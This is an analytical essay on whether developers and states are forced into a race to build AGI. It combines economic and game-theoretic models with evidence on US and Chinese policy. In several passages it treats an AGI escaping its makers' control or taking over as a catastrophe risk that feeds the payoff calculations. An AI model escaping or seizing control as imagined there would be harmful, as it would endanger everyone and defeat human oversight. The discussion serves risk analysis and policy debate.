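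The United States and the Soviet Union could each decide for themselves whether biological weapons were worth having. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons added little to nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. The United States never restarted its programme, even after defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet one, and it is hard to identify anything the Soviet Union gained.

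The benefits of geoengineering look much larger. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight could limit global warming. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that this could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion. For decades climate scientists treated even research on it as taboo, and campaigners blocked small experiments. The taboo has weakened, and a British government agency agreed in 2025 to fund some outdoor tests, but no country has deployed the technology.

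AI Impacts identifies a weakness in its own examples. Nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate, so no single company or country stood to earn the full trillions that geoengineering might be worth. AI companies, however, charge their customers directly. Geoengineering therefore shows that scientists and the public can hold back a technology that is valuable to humanity, which is easier than holding back one that is profitable to its makers.

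### What economists expect from competition

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition or monopoly produces more invention. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with market power drive progress, because they can afford research and keep the profits from it. Companies have little reason to invent products that rivals will immediately copy.

Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. If a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its product and could earn $12 billion from a better one, inventing the better one is worth $2 billion a year to the monopolist but $12 billion to a newcomer who would take over the market. Google was slow to release its chatbot, which fits Arrow's theory, but it paid for the research behind the chatbot with search profits, which fits Schumpeter's.

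Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined the two effects in *Competition and Innovation*. In their model, companies that are level with each other innovate to escape competition, and they gain more by pulling ahead when competition is fiercer. But fierce competition discourages a company that has fallen behind, because if it catches up, its rival will compete away its profits. When competition is weak, most industries consist of level rivals under little pressure to innovate, so more competition leads them to innovate more. When competition is intense, one company soon pulls ahead, and most industries come to have a leader and a discouraged follower. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an inverted U. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the American patents of British companies.

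Frontier AI developers are close together, so on this model rivalry should push them to innovate, as long as competition does not wipe out the profits of whoever pulls ahead. But the data come from ordinary industries and measure how much companies innovate, so they can't show whether a particular invention would appear without competition.

Other economists, including Glenn Loury in 1979, used models of patent races to ask whether rivals spend too much in total. An example with invented numbers shows how they can. The first company to make an invention wins $100 billion. Anyone can enter by building a laboratory for $4 billion, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of success per year. Money also loses 5% of its value for each year of waiting. With n laboratories, the prize is worth 100 × n/(n + 1) billion dollars today.

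Companies keep entering until the expected prize just covers their costs, which happens at 24 laboratories. They succeed in ten months on average, but together they spend $96 billion on a prize worth $96 billion, leaving no net gain. Four laboratories would have needed five years and spent $16 billion on a prize worth $80 billion, for a gain of $64 billion. Companies overspend because each one considers its own chance of winning and ignores how much it lowers the others' chances.

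Haste is easier to justify when an invention is worth far more to the public than to its inventor. In this example, 24 laboratories would be the right number if society gained 25 times as much as the winner. That ratio is plausible, since William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If haste made the invention more dangerous, the right number would be lower. Either way, a single laboratory would also succeed, after 20 years on average, and would expect to make a large profit. In models like this one, a race makes the invention arrive sooner but isn't needed to produce it.

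### Where AGI differs

The four biggest American spenders on data centres expect to invest more than twice as much in 2026 as Apollo cost in total. Governments have rarely spent on that scale without a rival, so if AGI were like Apollo in other ways, this would strongly support the claim that reaching AGI requires a race. But most of the money for AI comes from private companies, which can earn it back long before anyone reaches AGI.

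Nobody would have paid for an unfinished Moon rocket. The bomb was also close to an all-or-nothing bet, and Ord notes that governments hesitated because they might spend a fortune and get no weapon. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model while they work on the next, so customers pay for much of the research and investors can see whether the method still works. The nearest precedent is the genome project, which also produced useful results before it was finished. When Celera threatened the project's funding in 1998, supporters could reply that scientists around the world were already using the project's unfinished data, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of its rules on sharing.

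The income that makes a race less necessary also makes AI harder to slow down and developers less likely to stop of their own accord. Verfassungsblog's survey found that countries had more often given up technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. They were also more likely to give up a technology if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Maas thought in 2022 that these conditions were weak or missing for AI. Public hostility has grown since then, and American voters backed nearly all of the local measures against data centres in November 2026, but the profits have grown too.

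AGI also lacks an agreed test. Anyone with a television could see who had reached the Moon first. The end of the genome race was less clear, since the rivals declared a tie over rough drafts and scientists did not publish a truly complete human genome until 2022. Researchers cannot even agree whether AGI already exists. If a company announced that it had built AGI, rivals would deny the claim or make the same one, so no single event is likely to end the contest as Apollo 11 did.

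Rivals may also misjudge who is ahead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning by the engineer Missy Cummings that progress in AI is relatively easy to fake, and that a convincing fake could lead other countries to spend heavily trying to copy abilities that nobody has. Measuring how far a rival's unreleased model is from AGI would be much harder than counting Soviet missiles, which American intelligence was eventually able to do.

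## Do the incentives force developers to race?

Incentives can force developers to race to AGI, but they don't have to. People who call a race inevitable usually argue that even those who would rather go slowly will have to hurry because somebody else will. If leaders think a hastily built AGI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If they think a catastrophe is likely enough, each does better by holding back as long as the others hold back too, and the outcome then depends on how much they trust one another.

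### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a general theory that competition makes societies adopt technologies they might have preferred to refuse. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled an old saying among historians that technology merely opens a door, and replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his view, if one group uses a new technology to gain wealth or military power, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. This can happen without a war, because people foresee the danger and adapt in advance.

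Dafoe's main example is Japan, which was free to refuse guns only as long as stronger countries left it alone. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese forgot how. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back the next year with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

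The theory explains the spread of useful technologies better than it explains a race to have them first. Japan began adopting them very late, yet within a century it was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia. Dafoe's interviewer pointed out that the sea had protected Japan in the meantime. A country that adopted AGI late could likewise catch up, unless the leader had already gained a decisive strategic advantage. Dafoe also thinks military competition has weakened in modern times, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politicians.

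Competition also eliminates only some mistakes. If a society adopts something that ruins it, its rivals survive and can learn from its example. But an AGI that escaped its makers' control could kill cautious societies along with reckless ones, so caution would bring no competitive advantage. Whether leaders who foresee this would go ahead anyway depends on what they expect to gain and lose, which we can model precisely with game theory.

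### Two countries and one AGI

Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are each tempted to betray the other, though both would serve less time if both stayed silent than if both talked.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), applies the idea to two countries. In its model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and hold the same beliefs about the stakes. Exactly one will build AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than 50%. If either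 accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. That improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also subtracts c from the country's payoff. If the improvement is worth more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other keeps to the baseline. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which both accelerate and a better one in which neither does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt.

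Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then improves a country's prospects by 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Cost of a catastrophe (c) | Neither accelerates | A country accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Only its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 35 | 19 |

In both rows, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too, because it bears c either way. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as an assumption that future work could change. If the second racer added another 20 to c, racing together would be worth 30 in the first row and 15 in the second. A country would then do better to let its rival race alone, so the extra danger from a second racer can matter as much as the danger from the first.

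*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, gives a less optimistic picture of cooperation between the United States and China. In Root's model, mutual cooperation would give the two countries the highest economic growth, but in the simplest version of the game each side's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation can become possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals. In both RAND models, cooperation therefore depends heavily on how dangerous racing is for the racers themselves.

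### When it pays to hold back

Some writers who take that danger seriously deny that AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, a rival would have good reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would also be deadly to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, as long as it can trust the others to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries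 towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an August post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, makes it possible to calculate how much danger this takes. Let W be the value of winning the race, L the value of losing it and D the value of a catastrophe, where L and D are negative. Let p be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI and causes the catastrophe. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets 0. If one side builds it alone, that side can expect

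(1 − p)W + pD.

It does better to hold back if this is less than 0, which means that p|D| is greater than (1 − p)W. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > W/(W + |D|).

If the probability of catastrophe is below a certain threshold, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above the threshold, each side wants to hold back if the other will, which makes it a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

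The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote in 2026 that "we cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to". Ash argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. The formula gives a figure that high only for someone who thinks human extinction is no worse than victory is good. Few people would say that outright, though some leaders may come close. A commenter on the post observed that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. Such a leader has more to gain by winning, and less to lose if they would otherwise die soon.

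The formula also clarifies Katzke and Futerman's argument. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing from winning that it would not get from mutual restraint. Its W is therefore 0, and any risk of catastrophe makes the game a stag hunt. But people who want AGI usually also hope for wealth, cures or military supremacy, and the more they hope to gain, the greater the danger must be to make restraint attractive.

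Counting mutual restraint as 0 obscures whether two countries agree never to build AGI or agree to build it later and more carefully. If they agree to build it later, they only postpone the benefits, so W is just the advantage of having AGI sooner and ahead of the other side. The relevant danger is also just the part that waiting would remove, so there would be little reason to wait if waiting made AGI no safer.

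### How much trust restraint takes

A leader can't decide what to do just from knowing that the game is a stag hunt, because the two sides may still fail to trust each other. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90, which puts the threshold at a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel and each side's expected payoff is −90p, where p is the probability of catastrophe.

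| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Neither builds | A side builds alone | Both build | Only its rival builds | How sure it must be that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Building is better even if it is certain |
| 0.12 | 0 | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |

At 0.05, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.12, holding back leaves a side 2 points better off than building if its rival also holds back, but 8.8 points worse off if its rival builds. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival will hold back is at least 8.8/(8.8 + 2), or about 81%. At 0.2, holding back gains 10 points if the rival also holds back and loses 8 if the rival builds, so the required chance falls to about 44%.

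With these payoffs, the confidence a side needs that its rival will hold back is (1 − p)W/(p|D|). This equals 100% at the threshold, so restraint is very fragile just above it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation with China should be possible by their own estimates. But a leader who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good would need to be certain that the rival will hold back. If that leader thought the rival equally likely to build or hold back, the risk would have to exceed about 18% for restraint to be the better choice.

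Fear of losing also raises the trust that restraint requires, although the post is right that it cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the threshold depends only on W and D. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, a leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% would need to be 71% sure that the rival would hold back, up from 44%. This is the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that still holds under the formula. He wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might be left behind permanently, which would make any agreement unstable.

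Two examples from Katzke and Futerman show how much the incentive to race depends on the assumed payoffs. In the first, America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and America considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. America therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. In the second, each side gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those payoffs, a side does better by holding back if it is just over 11% sure that its rival will too. The numbers in both examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real payoffs.

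In a rival theory, the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an investment that each side can make now or later. A catastrophe would hit both sides, whoever caused it, so the harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares its options. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe enlarges that region because it increases the expected loss without changing anyone's decision.

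The same cancellation occurs in the table above, but only when the rival builds. At a 20% risk, a side whose rival builds gets −18 by building too and −26 by holding back. That difference of 8 would be the same if the catastrophe were ten times worse. If the rival holds back, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out, because a side that also holds back avoids it altogether. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would reduce the trust a side needs to hold back from 44% to about 4%. In this simple game, the cancellation argument works only if somebody is going to build AGI regardless, so it can't prove that somebody will. The 2025 paper itself derives conditions under which the suicide region disappears.

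### Payoff tables and the reasons behind them

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They start with a payoff table that a supporter of racing might draw, then change it twice. The first change lowers the payoff when both countries race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely: AI takeover, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Aligning AI, or making it act as its users and designers intend, would directly remove only the risk of AI takeover.

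The second change lowers the payoff for racing alone, because winning may not bring dominance. A rival could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or even bomb them. The fourth row below applies the same two arguments to every outcome they affect.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | A country races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
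| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both arguments applied throughout | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the particular numbers. By that standard, their first change makes no difference, since the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second change removes the dilemma only because it lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. If the payoff had fallen to 3.5, racing would still be best whatever the rival did.

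Even at 3, the case for restraint is weak. A country does just as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. It should therefore race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back. Game theorists call racing a weakly dominant strategy in this case.

The two philosophers' written arguments justify bigger changes to the payoffs than they make. An AGI that escapes control is dangerous even if only one country raced to build it, so the danger should lower both countries' payoffs in that case too. And if the winner can't dominate the loser, losing is less terrible, so the loser's payoff should rise. If each argument is worth one point wherever it applies, the two changes to the loser's payoff cancel out. The result is the fourth row, a real stag hunt in which a country should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will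 too. If each argument is worth only half a point, racing alone again has the same payoff as mutual restraint. The arguments support the direction of each change, but the tables don't contain the estimates needed to tell whether the changes are large enough to alter the game.

### More players and more rounds

More than two developers could build AGI. Suppose five have an equal chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the other payoffs are as before. A developer should then hold back only if each of its four rivals is about 80% likely to do so. With a single rival, 44% was enough. The number of developers may also grow. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a breakthrough becomes much more likely once computing is so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment.

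Developers also choose their pace repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. The threat of years of retaliation may be enough to deter players from cheating. AGI complicates this because the game ends when somebody builds it. Abraham and colleagues therefore model a series of rounds, each with a fixed chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, the two countries earn something from ordinary AI. Both keep to the baseline pace unless one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

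In the earlier example, accelerating alone improved a country's prospects by 16 and a catastrophe was a loss of 10. If played once, that game is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose it is repeated, and each round of ordinary AI earns a country 5 if neither accelerates, 3 if both do and 8 if it accelerates alone. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% per round, a country that cheats gains 6.1 in the short term but loses 28 through extra danger and lost future income, so both keep to the baseline. If the chance is 90%, it gains 14.9 and loses only 10.2. Cooperation breaks down once the chance exceeds about 58%.

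An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI seems closer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verification slows the race during development but causes instability in a final "breakout" stage. Retaliation also requires each side to notice when the other cheats. And repetition can make competition worse, as it does in Root's model.

In other games, a dilemma appears only over many rounds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. A player who is unsafe alone earns even more. In a single round, each player would therefore rather both be unsafe than both be safe, which game theorists call a deadlock. But the danger from unsafe choices accumulates. Once the maximum danger exceeds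 about 13%, two players who are always safe earn more overall than two who are always unsafe, even though the unsafe option still earns more in every round.

A race to AGI could also start as a deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint. This happens if the risk of catastrophe is very small and the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing, as it might be for two American companies that don't expect to be conquered by each other. If winning is worth 10, losing −4 and a catastrophe −90, both sides prefer to race whenever the risk of catastrophe is below about 3%. They would then have no interest in an agreement to hold back, even if both were certain to keep it.

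An unequal start changes how much each side must trust the other before it holds back. Suppose the risk is 20%, the payoffs are the original 10, −10 and −90, and the leader would win 80% of the time if both sides built. The leader then has to be 56% sure that the follower will hold back. The follower has to be only 24% sure of the leader, because it gains little by joining a race it will probably lose.

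Followers may be less patient than this, since falling behind led players in the experiment to make unsafe choices. A follower in the simple model can only join the race or stay out, whereas a real company can also try to catch up by taking more risks.

### Leaders who disagree about the danger

In most of these models, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that one leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 20%, with the payoffs unchanged. The optimist sees a prisoner's dilemma and builds. The pessimist would prefer that nobody build, but if the pessimist knows what the optimist believes, the expected payoff is −18 from building and −26 from holding back. Both therefore race, though the pessimist thinks the result is terrible. With many developers, one optimist who can build AGI is enough to start such a race.

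Leaders can also disagree about how much winning or losing the race matters. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, and the enemy could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, both winning and losing matter less than many supporters of racing think. If they are worth 3 and −3 instead of 10 and −10, the threshold falls from 10% to about 3%, and even the optimist should hold back if at least 63% sure that the pessimist will.

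But Fearon's argument weakens the incentive to race only if the optimist believes it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. A leader who is convinced that AGI would defeat nuclear weapons will still see the larger prize and may race for it.

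## Are the United States and China racing each other to AGI?

By late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government was clearly racing to AGI. American leaders often say they are in a race with China, but they have also let China buy advanced American chips. China's official plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, although several Chinese companies want to build AGI. American companies come much closer to racing for AGI than either government.

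### What a state race would look like

A government can want to lead in AI without racing to AGI. Katzke and Futerman make this distinction about the United States, where the dominant political view is that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which it could do without trying to reach superintelligence first. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly separates military from economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons would guard its best systems closely, even from neutral countries that might leak them. A government that wanted economic victory would act more as if it were trying to secure oil.

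| | A state racing to AGI | A state that wants the economic benefits of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared goals | Names AGI or superintelligence as a target | Sets targets for growth and for how widely people use AI |
| Public money | Funds an AGI project whether or not it can earn money | Supports AI companies and their customers |
| Computing power | Gathers the best chips in one or two projects | Spreads chips among many users |
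| Secrecy | Keeps its best models from foreigners | Sells its models or gives them away |
| Talent and publication | Limits what researchers publish and where they travel | Lets researchers publish and change jobs |

Some policies would suit both a state racing to build superintelligence and one that only wants to lead in AI, so they don't show which kind of state is adopting them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, discusses this problem in a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. People who expect superintelligence will push their country to build it first. Others will think that sounds like fantasy but will support some of the same policies to stay ahead in an important technology. The most useful evidence is therefore conduct that would make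 sense for only one kind of state.

### American words and American chips

In 2024, a congressional commission made the clearest official call for a race when it recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. But the commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation is better evidence of what some influential people want than of what the government is doing.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and its first line describes a race for "global dominance in AI". Most of its proposals would help American companies build and sell. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense. According to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House adviser David Sacks defined victory as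 a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Officials who believe that are competing for customers rather than racing to AGI.

Trump's own statements are harder to interpret. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and thought that winning would help deal with its risks. He did not explain what winning would mean, or mention AGI.

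Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racing government to avoid slowing its own developers and to try to slow its competitors. The last two American administrations have each done roughly half of this. President Biden's officials began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT's release, some of them came to believe that AGI was near and would bring lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Axios reporters who spoke to them privately concluded that they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". But Biden also signed an executive order on AI that, in Sacks's opinion, "hamstrung" American companies. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office and later loosened the restrictions on chips.

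The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. Chinese developers most obviously lack chips. The chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed bans on chip shipments. In a debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the remark as evidence that the restrictions were working.

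Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Someone planning for a long race might agree, since a dependent China would be easier to cut off later. But someone who expected AGI within a few years would hardly strengthen the main rival in the meantime. The policy makes more sense as commerce. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's priority as exporting the "American AI technology stack", and attributes the change partly to technology executives seeking profits abroad.

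Public spending has been modest too. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2021, but the four biggest American spenders on data centres now invest more than that every day. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutters set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who according to Rendall and colleagues included most of the government's AI staff. It would be odd for a government starting its own AGI project to do this. A government could still race by leaving the work to companies and removing obstacles for them, and this is the most plausible argument that the United States is racing.

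### China's plans and speeches

American fears of losing to China date largely from 2017, when China's State Council announced a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan is now a poor guide to what Chinese leaders want, because AI has changed so much since then.

China's later plans concentrate on applying AI. The most comprehensive is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help the country cope with demographic change. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. Even that mention may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It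 suggests a technology with many uses, like electricity, more than a threshold that somebody will cross first.

China's president took the same position in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". None of the four principles he proposed mentions AGI. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, AI application centres set up jointly with six groups of countries, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

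Xi's speech isn't conclusive evidence of what China is doing, because no head of state would announce a bid for dominance to foreign guests. Its promises are better evidence than its principles, because keeping them would take resources and would win users and allies for China. Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, apparently a complaint about American restrictions.

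Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods were promising but probably inadequate. They found no sign of investment in the style of the Manhattan Project. The government had instead tried to supply more computing power and data to companies of all sizes. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state AGI project would require. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, September 2026) still described Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

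Some of China's conduct fits a race better. Amadori and colleagues point to a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that China had warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might be pressured to reveal secrets or detained as bargaining chips. The investment covers much more than AGI. A racing state would restrict its experts' travel in this way, but a state might also do so to protect the leaders of any valuable industry.

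### China's companies

Chinese companies talk about AGI more than their government does. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. But Chinese companies have spent far less on it than American ones. By Transformer's count, Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing in other ways because of industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, lists efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training language models with more and more computing power to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI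 must be able to interact with the physical world, a view that would favor investment in robots.

Chinese companies also give away models that a racing state would presumably keep. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credited DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the world standard for open models, which anyone can download and run. They expected the government to keep supporting this practice because it earns goodwill and foreign users. But the open models would be stronger evidence against a race if China were in the lead, because a country that is behind has less to protect and more to gain from outsiders who improve its models. A Chinese company could also publish a good model and keep a better one private.

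China's restraint may be a choice or a result of its chip shortage. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If the shortage is the main reason, China might start racing once it had enough chips, and the H200 sales would help it get them sooner. If Chinese leaders care more about factories and economic growth than about AGI, extra chips would mostly go to factories and services.

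Beijing's treatment of Nvidia suggests that the shortage is only part of the explanation. In 2025 the government summoned the company over a suspected hidden capability in its chips, which Nvidia denied building. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to ban such chips from government and defence purchases and push harder to make its own. A state might refuse good chips if it were preparing for a contest over decades, but it would probably take every one it could get if it hoped to reach AGI in a year or two.

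### Who built the story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of this story circulate almost only in the West and don't match how people in China describe their own work on AI. In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

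The Transformer article is based on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examine the technology industry's part. One of their earliest cases is from 2017. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

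Other companies used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare found the same argument in advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws.

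Companies have even used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that America must restrict chip sales to beat China, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. This suggests that companies often invoke "beating China" to justify policies they already wanted.

The claim that there is a race can be true even if companies profit from it. Transformer grants that some of the people who warn of a race sincerely believe in it. It also traces much of Biden's chip policy to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks. That foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds that the story of a race also owes much to officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh's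 studies give good reasons to distrust American statements about China, but showing what China is doing requires evidence from China itself.

### Chinese talk of superintelligence

The evidence from China has begun to change. According to Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), experts used to insist that the country was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will be enormously important. But Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that two "barely controlled AI races" were under way, one between companies and the other between the superpowers.

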